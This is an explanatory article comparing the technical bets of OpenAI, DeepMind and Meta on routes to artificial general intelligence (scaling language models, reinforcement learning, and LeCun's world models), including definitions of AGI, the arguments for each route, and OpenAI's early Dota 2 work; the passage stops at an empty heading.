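# How OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta bet on different technical routes to artificial general intelligence

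## The three bets and how to test whether they mattered

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, unlike a program that can only play chess or only translate. The goal dates back to the 1950s, but the term is newer. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for the title of a book, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

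OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have become known for different beliefs about what would produce AGI. OpenAI's is that language models, the programs behind chatbots, would reach it if they were made larger. DeepMind's is that software agents would learn general intelligence by trial and error in games and simulations. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, chief AI scientist Yann LeCun held that language models are a dead end and that machines need a model of how the world works. Acting on any of these beliefs meant making a technical bet by committing staff, computing power and time to one route before there was clear evidence that it would work.

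### Terms

All three routes use neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. To train a network to tell cats from dogs, a training procedure feeds it labelled photographs, compares its output with each label, and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The numbers that set the strength of the connections are the network's parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey of the rival routes. "Deep learning" is the usual name for training networks with many layers of units.

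A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text, as a phone keyboard does on a small scale when it suggests "you" after "thank". These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words, so "unhelpful" might enter the model as "un", "help" and "ful". In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of existing text. Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters, data and computing power rather than a new design.

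Pretraining is one kind of self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. Anyone can try it with a newspaper by covering the last word of a sentence, guessing it, then uncovering it. Facebook, in a 2018 post about its AI lab, gave the example of training a machine to predict the next frames in video clips. LeCun champions self-supervised learning, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, credits it with fuelling the rise of GPT models. His objection to language models is largely about what a machine should predict, and from what data.

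Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward. A dog learns to sit this way, by trying various things and repeating whatever earned a biscuit. In a game, the reward can be the score. Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining, often with verifiable rewards, which depend on an automatic check such as a software test or a known answer to a mathematics problem.

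A driver backing out of a tight parking space pictures where the front bumper will swing before turning the wheel. The driver is using a world model, which predicts how a situation will change in response to an action and so makes planning possible. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a design for giving machines something similar. It predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every detail. In the driver's case, that summary would include the positions of the other cars but not the movement of each leaf on the trees behind them.

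Grounding is the link between words and the things they refer to. Someone who has only read about lemons can correctly write that they are sour, but can't connect the word to the taste of one. One of the disputes is whether text alone can give a machine enough grounding.

### The three labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the oldest of the three labs, in 2010. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) described its mission as answering the world's biggest questions by "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". The founders drew on neuroscience as well as machine learning. Google later bought the company, and in 2023 merged it with its Google Brain lab to form Google DeepMind. DeepMind's bet was that an agent, a program that acts in an environment and gets feedback on its actions, could acquire general intelligence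 through reinforcement learning if the environments were rich enough. It started with games because they run fast and provide a score. Google DeepMind counts DQN among its early breakthroughs. This program learned 49 Atari games from the raw pixels on the screen, with no instruction except to maximise the score.

Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, created its lab, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), in late 2013. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, travelled to a research conference to recruit for it, and that LeCun joined that December as founding director. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, told Fortune (2020) that the company had long avoided research with no direct tie to a product. LeCun nevertheless gave FAIR the explicit goal of human-like intelligence. He bet that machines would reach it by learning world models from observation, mostly of video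 and other sensory data, and then planning with them. Shortly before he left Meta in 2025, he said of large language models (LLMs), "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs".

OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Its funders committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. Its stated aim was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity. OpenAI became known for betting that a model trained to predict text would become generally intelligent if it were made larger and given more data and computing power, without a fundamentally new design. In its founding announcement, OpenAI praised deep learning but did not commit to this or any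 other route within it (OpenAI, 2015).

These labels simplify a lot. OpenAI began with reinforcement learning, and in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) Altman lists a program that played the video game Dota 2 among the foundational results of 2017, alongside an early language model. DeepMind also built language models. Almost all such models use the transformer, a network design invented in 2017 by Google Brain, the sister lab that later merged with DeepMind. FAIR released a language model, Llama, early in 2023. In a post for FAIR's tenth anniversary that year, Meta celebrated Llama but also predicted that world models would overcome the limitations of current AI.

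Meta is the awkward case because its chief scientist, LeCun, held the conviction and the company may not have shared it. In January 2024 Zuckerberg adopted AGI as Meta's long-term goal. At about the same time, LeCun told an audience in Davos that "we're missing something really, really big" (Axios, *Meta's "general intelligence" quest*, 2024).

### What each lab means by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "generally smarter than humans". Neither was easy to apply when money depended on it. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026)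 follows their attempts. According to documents that came to light in December 2024, AGI would be achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. By Willison's reading, they dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. One day earlier, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had restated OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, this time without defining AGI.

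Hassabis wants a stricter standard. In an interview that CMSWire published, he defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities and objected to turning the term into marketing. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes an "Einstein test" he has proposed, which would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity. Legg separates two thresholds that Hassabis treats as one. According to The Decoder's summary of his view, "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" can also achieve exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories.

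Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, tried to make this measurable. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They propose giving an AI system and a representative sample of adults the same unpublished tasks, then reporting what share of the adults the system outperforms in each faculty. Because the faculties are reported separately, a high average would not hide a weakness in one of them. They expect a system below the human median in even one faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks.

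Meta never settled on a definition of AGI. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition", and in 2025 he reorganised the company's AI work around "superintelligence", which Fortune (2025) pointed out also has no agreed meaning. LeCun rejects the term AGI outright. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general, only well adapted to the tasks that mattered in human evolution. They note that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is poor at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program. They suggest replacing AGI with the idea of a system that can learn to exceed people at any human task, and can also learn useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns. Hassabis has replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle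 learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains have little time, memory or data.

Whether a bet succeeded depends partly on how AGI is defined. A system that does most paid office work better than people do, but needs months of retraining for an unfamiliar job and has never produced a new theory, could plausibly count as AGI under OpenAI's charter. It would fail Hassabis's test and score badly on speed of learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims of AGI, argues that performance is only as general as the set of tasks used to measure it, and that the party making the claim usually chooses those tasks. LeCun and his co-authors say openly that their preferred target points towards self-supervised learning and world models. Meeting a rival's definition is therefore a harder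 test of a bet than meeting the definition its own backers chose.

### Did the conviction shape the lab?

Whether a conviction shaped a lab and whether it was true are separate questions, and evidence for one does little to settle the other. A lab's leaders can sincerely believe something while money, rivals or accident determines what the lab does. They can also be right and still lose the argument inside their own company.

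For the influence of a conviction, three checks help.

- **The conviction is on record before the decision.** Memories tidy themselves. Altman wrote in 2025 that after the results of 2017 "we knew we needed to scale up", which may well be accurate, but he wrote it knowing how the story went. Meta's anniversary post concedes the general point, that for every breakthrough there were hundreds of ideas that did not pan out and that a timeline leaves them off. An email, talk or paper from before the decision is worth more than a recollection.
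- **Another route was within the lab's reach.** If a lab had the people, the computing power and the published methods for only one approach, its beliefs explain little about why it took that approach.
- **The lab gave something up by not taking the other route.** Computing power is scarce, and so are good researchers. A lab that funds every approach about equally has not placed a bet, whatever its chief scientist tells the press.

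A conviction can pass all three tests and still be only part of the reason for a lab's choices. The other obvious reason is commercial. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, any large AI company had a reason to build language models, whether or not its scientists believed in them. Earlier decisions are therefore better evidence of conviction than later ones, except where a lab kept to another route after ChatGPT even though doing so hurt it.

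### Was the conviction right?

OpenAI and DeepMind each claim that their route is sufficient, meaning that following it far enough will produce general intelligence, and both could be right. LeCun claims that scaling language models is not sufficient and that world models are necessary. An AGI produced by scaling alone would refute his first claim, but the lack of one so far does not refute OpenAI's, since more scaling might still produce it. LeCun could also be right that general intelligence needs a world model but wrong that language models cannot supply one. Some researchers argue that a network trained only to predict text builds a partial world model inside itself.

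No single kind of evidence settles this. Theory can show that a route must fail, or could succeed, under stated assumptions, but real systems may not match those assumptions. A controlled experiment changes one ingredient, such as model size or reward type, and holds the rest fixed. It comes closest to isolating a cause, though usually on a smaller scale or a narrower task than the bet is about. Deployed systems show what a route has achieved outside the laboratory, but they mix the routes. Today's leading language models go through pretraining and then heavy reinforcement learning, and Burnell and colleagues add that the ability people credit to a model depends partly on the tools and software around it. Comparing deployed systems also favours whichever route has had the most money. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world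 models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", comparing them to a language model from 2019. Expert opinion covers the future, which the other kinds of evidence can't address directly. But many of the experts run or fund companies that depend on the answer, and their forecasts are better evidence of what informed people believe than of which route will work.

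## The arguments for each route

Researchers at each lab have argued for its route in writing, but mostly after the lab had chosen it. DeepMind was eleven years old when its researchers published their fullest argument for reinforcement learning, and LeCun had been at Facebook for more than eight years when he set out his own design in a position paper. The texts are therefore a better guide to the reasoning for each route than to why the lab first chose it.

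### Scaling

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into programs, and that methods with less built-in knowledge and more computation had later overtaken them. In chess, a program that relied on massive search surpassed those designed around human understanding of the game, and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract in speech recognition, and neural networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors in computer vision. Sutton attributed this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Programs that rely on built-in knowledge improve quickly and then plateau,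 he argued, while methods that can use more computation keep improving. He concluded that researchers should prefer general methods of this kind, and named two, search and learning.

Sutton's four cases, chosen in hindsight, can't prove a law, and his law holds only while computation is the bottleneck. If good text runs out first, cheaper chips will not help a system that learns only from text. Sutton also didn't favour text prediction over other kinds of learning. He wanted agents that "discover like we can", and a model trained on written records of past discoveries looks like the opposite.

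The essayist Gwern drew a bolder conclusion from GPT-3 in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. On the strong version of the hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that can grow, they only need to train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything in the data. On a weaker version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, researchers must first invent separate algorithms for the different parts of a mammal's brain and can then scale up each one.

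The reason to expect so much from text is an argument about prediction, which Gwern calls the pretraining thesis. Ilya Sutskever made the same argument as OpenAI's chief scientist, using the example of a detective novel. If the last page reads "the murderer is", a model that reliably predicts the next word must have worked out who did it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Text carries traces of whatever produced it, including physical events, people's motives and chains of reasoning.
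2. A model that ignores those causes will mispredict some texts, so it can reach the lowest possible error only by representing them.
3. Training a large enough network on enough text brings its error close to that minimum.
4. Such a network will therefore end up with a working model of the world and of human thought.

Gwern tracks a model's training in bits per character, a measure of its average prediction error. Random guessing scores 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers the score to about 5, learning words lowers it to 3 or 4, and the model's sentences begin to make sense at around 2. People score about 0.7. The later gains are tiny. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the score by less than 0.02 bits, and keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead lowers it by even less. In Gwern's view, most of what we call intelligence lies in those last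 fractions of a bit, because they include errors such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt.

The doubtful step in this argument is that training will produce a network that uses such traces, though few people would dispute that text carries them or that a perfect predictor would have to use them. If understanding reduces error so little, a network might use its capacity to memorise more facts and never come to understand. Gwern listed this among his earlier doubts, along with the possibility that training might need more text than exists or an entirely different design. GPT-3 persuaded him because it had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to. That was evidence that scaling could bring some new abilities but not that it would bring all of them, and Gwern admitted that nobody he knew of could say which abilities a further fall in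 error would produce. Sutskever has since become more cautious about scaling. Transformer quotes him calling 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and saying that the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

### Reinforcement learning

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that prediction alone cannot be sufficient for intelligence, because a forecast of what will happen does not determine what an agent should do. The paper, by four DeepMind employees including Sutton, proposes instead that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve one end, maximising reward. A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and bluff other squirrels about the location. Even a trivial reward might be enough, since an agent that got one point for every round pebble it collected could earn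 more by understanding tides, using vehicles, persuading people to help and eventually founding a pebble-collecting company.

Their argument has this form:

1. In an environment as complex as the natural world, earning a lot of reward takes perception, memory, language, social skill and the other abilities that people associate with intelligence.
2. An agent that is good enough at maximising reward in such an environment will therefore have those abilities.
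3. Agents can become that good by trial and error.
4. Powerful reinforcement learning agents could therefore amount to AGI.

The best example in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It learned openings, tactics and endgames together, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike many real-world tasks.

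TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complained that Silver and colleagues kept asserting it without specific evidence. The complaint has some force, because they define a good agent as one that does well at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". It is then close to true by definition that a good agent has whatever abilities the reward requires. The open question is whether a real algorithm can learn those abilities from a feasible amount of experience. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee that it can, and concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They also count natural selection as a kind of reward maximisation, which suggests that the approach can work but is much less encouraging about how long it might take, since natural selection took billions of years.

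Other critics attack the idea of reward itself. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) challenges the assumption that a single number can stand for everything an agent should care about. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent a weighted mixture of aims, and treat problems with several separate objectives as special cases. Someone must then set the weights in advance. The designer of a kitchen robot, for example, would have to decide how much cleanliness is worth a small risk to a child. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, goes further, arguing that reward maximisation can't explain many of the activities Silver and colleagues list, including language, generalisation and imitation. But he is disputing how to explain intelligence, and engineers might succeed in building it through reward even if he is right about the origins of human intelligence.

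Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also argued that imitating people limits a system to human knowledge. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are not yet in the data, so a system that only imitates will not produce them. Silver and Sutton see a similar limit when human experts supply the rewards by judging a proposal before anyone has tried it, because the system can't then learn a strategy that the experts underrate. They would replace such judgements with "grounded rewards", which measure results. For an assistant that suggests cake recipes, a grounded reward would be whether the person who ate the cake liked it.

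They illustrate the cap with historical examples. An agent trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each view by forming hypotheses and testing them against the world. Hassabis's proposed test using the knowledge of 1911 reflects the same concern.

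A system that only copies human text is limited by what people have written, but that limit is higher than it sounds and can be partly exceeded. Each person knows only a small part of what has been written, and a system that could draw on all of it might do most paid work better than most people, which is OpenAI's definition of AGI. A laboratory report may also contain a result that surprised the chemists who wrote it, so predicting such reports perfectly would require more chemistry than the chemists knew beforehand. Silver and Sutton's example of new theorems is an odd one, because theorems follow from axioms that are already written down. Finding a new theorem takes search and a way to check proofs, but no new observations of the world.

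Advocates of learning from experience cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that combines human examples with learning from experience. AlphaProof writes proofs in a language a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This supports the claim that experience can take a system far beyond human examples, but not the stronger idea that a system could do without those examples.

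Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning lost ground to language models because agents that mastered games never moved from closed problems with a precise score to open-ended problems without one. They suggest that a neural network could compute a reward from real-world signals, such as heart rate or exam results, and adjust it according to whether the user is satisfied. They sketch this idea but give no results. They also note that agents can't gain physical experience faster than events happen in the physical world, so nobody can finish a drug trial overnight. Their forecast that experience will "dwarf" human data is most plausible in mathematics and software, where an agent can practise millions of times a day.

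### World models

LeCun's argument also starts from action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that a system must be able to predict the results of its actions to choose them sensibly, and that almost none of today's AI agents can. People and animals learn most of what they know about consequences by watching and handling the physical world, and he thinks text carries too little of that information. He thinks training a network to predict every pixel of a video fails too, because most of the detail is unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, a system may guess that another wall is coming but can't guess the pattern of the carpet. He therefore argues for learning a world model from sensory data with JEPA, which leaves such detail out of its predictions.

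LeCun laid out the design in the 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* and has repeated it in many talks since. In the version he presented at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), one module perceives the current state of the world and the world model predicts where a sequence of actions would lead. A cost module scores the outcome, and an actor module searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. Planning happens at several levels. To get from New York to Paris, a person first plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, then plans how to get a taxi, and only later how to stand up from the chair.

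LeCun presents this as a plan for research. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared the paper to explaining the principles of rockets without the details of how to build one. In a 2024 podcast excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said of planning at several levels that "nobody really knows how to do this in AI".

One objection, drawn from Sutton's history, is that a system divided into perception, memory, cost and planning modules looks like the kind of design he warned against, modelled on how people think they think. LeCun could reasonably reply that modern vision systems still use convolution, as Sutton himself notes. Convolution is built-in structure that makes a network look for the same pattern everywhere in an image, and LeCun built the first convolutional neural networks in the late 1980s. Some built-in structure evidently remains useful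 as systems grow, but the history offers no way to predict which.

LeCun's rivals have their own ways of getting a world model. Supporters of scaling expect a language model to develop one through prediction, while Silver and Sutton want their agents to plan with one and keep correcting it through experience. In his Harvard slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning except when a plan doesn't work out as predicted, and then to use it only to adjust the world model or the module that estimates future costs. So he mostly disagrees with DeepMind's route over how much trial and error a machine should need. He said in the podcast that grounding could also come from a simulated environment.

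### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument that language models can't reach artificial general intelligence is that their errors accumulate as they write. A language model predicts each token from the preceding text, including the tokens it has already written. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is constant and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, that probability is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.7% at 5,000. On his slide about the argument, LeCun calls such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still presenting the argument in September 2025, as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reported.

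The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors at different tokens are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" in the podcast. Without that assumption, the exact probability of a correct answer is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where each e is the chance of an error at that token given that every earlier token was correct. If that chance never drops below some fixed positive level, the product still shrinks exponentially. If it falls fast enough because the text so far leaves less and less room for error, the product levels off above zero, however long the answer becomes.

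A few invented cases show how much depends on this.

| Assumption | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, one token in 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% |
| Same share of wrong tokens, but in runs of ten | 90% | 61% |
| Independent errors, with nine in ten repaired later | 90% | 61% |
| 50 risky tokens at any length, each wrong 1% of the time | 61% | 61% |
| 9% of tokens risky, each wrong 1% of the time | 40% | 1.1% |

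Errors might cluster because a model that misreads a question gets a whole passage wrong. The average error rate would stay the same, but the model would have far fewer separate chances to fail.

The last two rows are relevant to the most direct published reply, *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). In it, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues divide an answer into a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a large remainder where grammar and context make errors unlikely. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. But if key tokens remain 9% of an answer as it gets longer, accuracy still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Their reply works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which they offer as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key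 tokens and the error rates for both kinds of token on one benchmark.

Correction makes a bigger difference in practice. A language model can't delete a token, but it can write that the previous step was wrong and redo it. On a strict reading of LeCun's definition, an answer with a mistake that the model later repairs never left the set of correct answers. So e should count only the errors that the model doesn't repair, and may be far smaller than the rate of visible mistakes. Users can also ask more than once. Suppose a model solves a problem 37% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a program can check the answer. Ten attempts will then include at least one correct answer 99% of the time. Even without a checker, taking the most common answer helps. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this method on a set of school mathematics problems. Repeated attempts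 don't help when the model lacks a fact, since it then tends to make the same mistake every time.

Dependence between errors can also raise the failure rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier mistake left in the text makes the next one more likely. The failure rate at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. With c at just 0.01, the rate is 2.7 times as high by step 100. The paper does not fit q or c to data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that errors do more damage when later tokens depend more strongly on earlier ones. It predicts that computer code, where most dependencies are local, should withstand errors better than poetry, where one early mistake can spoil the whole poem.

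*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still describes uncorrected early errors as the main structural weakness of generating text one token at a time. It proposes generating and correcting answers in segments, a much smaller change than the redesign LeCun proposes. Errors can also accumulate in LeCun's design, because his world model plans several steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Planning at several levels would shorten each chain of predictions, but nobody yet knows how to train a model to do this.

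### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's other calculation compares the amount of data a child receives through the eyes with the amount of text used to train a language model. In his 2024 Harvard lecture he assumed a training set of 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. With 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying 10 bytes a second, the child has received 16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million bytes, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, more than 50 times as much as the language model. LeCun infers that most human knowledge comes through the senses and that text provides too little information for learning how the world works.

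LeCun's figures are uncertain. The annotator of the podcast excerpts found an estimate for the optic nerve about a tenth as high as his, which would mean the child takes in only six times as much data as the text contains. By 2026 LeCun no longer claimed that the child took in more data. At a conference in Paris, he estimated both the text on the internet and the child's visual intake at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He drew the same conclusion from the new figures, which suggests that his argument never depended much on the ratio.

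Raw bytes are a poor measure in any case. By LeCun's figures, a child who looks at a wall for an hour receives 72 gigabytes, yet the child learns almost nothing new. If visual data is 58 times as redundant as text, even vision's original lead disappears once both are compressed. LeCun answers that self-supervised learning needs redundancy (Le, 2025, *Model Distillation*). He has a point, because a network can learn to predict a hidden part of its data only if the visible part carries information about it, and a stream with no redundancy would look like noise. But the comparison should then be of how much usable structure each source contains, which byte counts do not measure.

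Comparing words alone gives a more lopsided result. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day would have heard about 105 million words by the age of four, and calls even that absurdly high. LeCun's language model had read some 70,000 times as many. Children clearly make up the difference in some other way. They could be learning from sensory experience, as LeCun believes, or evolution could have given them a better learning mechanism. His calculation doesn't show which. People blind from birth miss nearly all the visual data and still develop normal intelligence, so vision in particular is not essential. But LeCun says in the podcast that touch has a similar bandwidth, so he could still make the weaker claim that a child needs some high-bandwidth sense.

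### What argument alone can settle

The arguments for prediction and for reward both hold almost by definition if the system is perfect. A perfect predictor of everything people write would have to be intelligent, and so would a perfect maximiser of reward in a world as complicated as this one. Gwern had long distrusted such arguments because algorithms that solve AI in theory already existed, and some of them would need computers bigger than the universe. Which route is better depends on how much data, computing power and time each needs to get close to perfect, and nobody can deduce that from first principles.

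By contrast, one sound proof would establish LeCun's claim that scaling will not work. It would have to cover every way of training and using a language model, including ways nobody had tried when he made the claim, but his formula covers only one.

Each argument leads to predictions that experiments can prove wrong. If believers in scaling are right, new abilities should keep appearing as prediction error falls, without a new design. If Silver and Sutton are right, systems trained on results should overtake systems trained on human examples, at least where results are easy to measure. If LeCun is right, language models should continue to become less reliable as tasks get longer, and should keep failing at tasks like clearing a dinner table, no matter how much text they are trained on.

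## OpenAI: from games to language models

OpenAI began with several projects and no settled route to AGI. Six months after announcing its founding, OpenAI (2016) published its technical goals under the names of Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk. They planned to measure how well an agent achieved its user's goals across many environments, and to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. They also wanted an agent that could follow complex instructions in plain language, and a single agent that could play a wide variety of games, a goal for which they credited DeepMind as their inspiration. They did not mention text prediction, and they wrote that "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal".

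For the measurements they used Gym, OpenAI's collection of standard tasks for testing reinforcement learning. Universe, which followed in December 2016, was harder because an agent had to operate games and websites from the pixels on the screen, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, Brockman recalled that the founders had imagined such an agent in November 2015 and thought it could take on any task people wanted help with. The agents of the time made little progress, and OpenAI retired Universe within two years.

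Private emails from 2016 support this. In February, Sutskever told Musk that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He wrote that such ideas came from talented people, and that massive computer clusters were well worth having but "play a less important role". OpenAI later became famous for nearly the opposite belief, that progress comes mainly from scale. Sutskever also wrote that the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now".

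These emails date from the time, but the parties to a lawsuit chose which ones to release. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and later sued it over its move towards profit. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of emails in its own defence, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines them with others from the court case. The selection probably over-represents messages about money and computers, since the two sides disputed the need for both. The trial didn't settle the history. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with OpenAI after its lawyers argued that Musk had known of the for-profit plans and sued too late.

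### OpenAI Five

OpenAI changed its mind about computing power while working on the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each player sees only the parts of the map near their own team. OpenAI started with a simplified one-against-one version, in which its program beat the world's best players in August 2017. It then built OpenAI Five to play the team game.

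*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with 159 million parameters. Most of them are in an LSTM, a design that predates the transformer and keeps a running memory of earlier inputs. Five copies of the network each controlled one character. About seven times a second, each copy received some 16,000 numbers describing what a human player could see and chose among thousands of possible actions. A game took around 20,000 such steps, compared with about 150 moves in Go.

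The program learned by self-play from a random start, without human games to imitate. It played 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat strategies it had abandoned. Its reward included points for gold, kills and other signs of progress as well as for winning. In an experiment with the one-against-one program, OpenAI (2018) rewarded only wins and losses. Training was about ten times slower, but the program still reached a semi-professional level.

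By June 2018 OpenAI Five was training on 128,000 ordinary processor cores and 256 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks. It played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota a day. That August it lost to professionals at the game's annual championship. OpenAI kept training it until it had used eight times as much computation, and on 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. By then it had played about 45,000 simulated years, according to OpenAI (2019). The whole run took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or nearly 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

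OpenAI then let anyone play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99% without the 3,140 games that people abandoned and OpenAI counted as wins. But the program played a reduced version of Dota, with 17 of the 117 characters, and followed hand-written rules about which items to buy. When the team tried 25 characters, the program learned the new ones too slowly to play them at a professional level in time for the match.

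The developers had expected to need new algorithms, especially ones that divide a long task into shorter ones, but they used a scaled-up version of an existing algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In the 2018 post they wrote that the results were "contrary to our own expectations upon starting the project", and after the win over OG they called scale "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem".

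The team's own measurements show smaller gains from scale than those remarks suggest. When Berner and colleagues used roughly eight times the hardware to process eight times as much experience at once, early training went only about 2.5 times faster. Reusing each piece of experience two or three times halved the speed. After the match, they also trained a fresh network on the final version of the game and software. It used a fifth of the computation and beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games, so the team had used much of the original computation while working out how to train the system. Brockman recalled gains more in proportion to scale. Lopatto (2026), covering the Musk trial for The Verge, quoted him as saying that in the first Dota experiments the number of processor cores doubled every week "and the AI got 2x better". He was talking about an earlier program and didn't say how he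 measured "better", so the published figures are the safer guide.

Sutskever's emails show that he quickly applied the lesson beyond the game. In June 2017, sixteen months after ranking computing clusters below ideas, he wrote to Musk that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". In July he asked to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000 and estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but he now expected researchers to find them if they had enough hardware for experiments.

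He expected to find them in games. In a section of the June email on self-play "as a key path to AGI", he called it "magical" because an opponent of equal ability always provides a challenge of the right difficulty. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had "a credible path (self-play in a competitive multiagent environment)", and cited Dota and DeepMind's AlphaGo as validation. At that point, OpenAI's leaders were privately describing an approach very similar to DeepMind's.

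### The sentiment neuron

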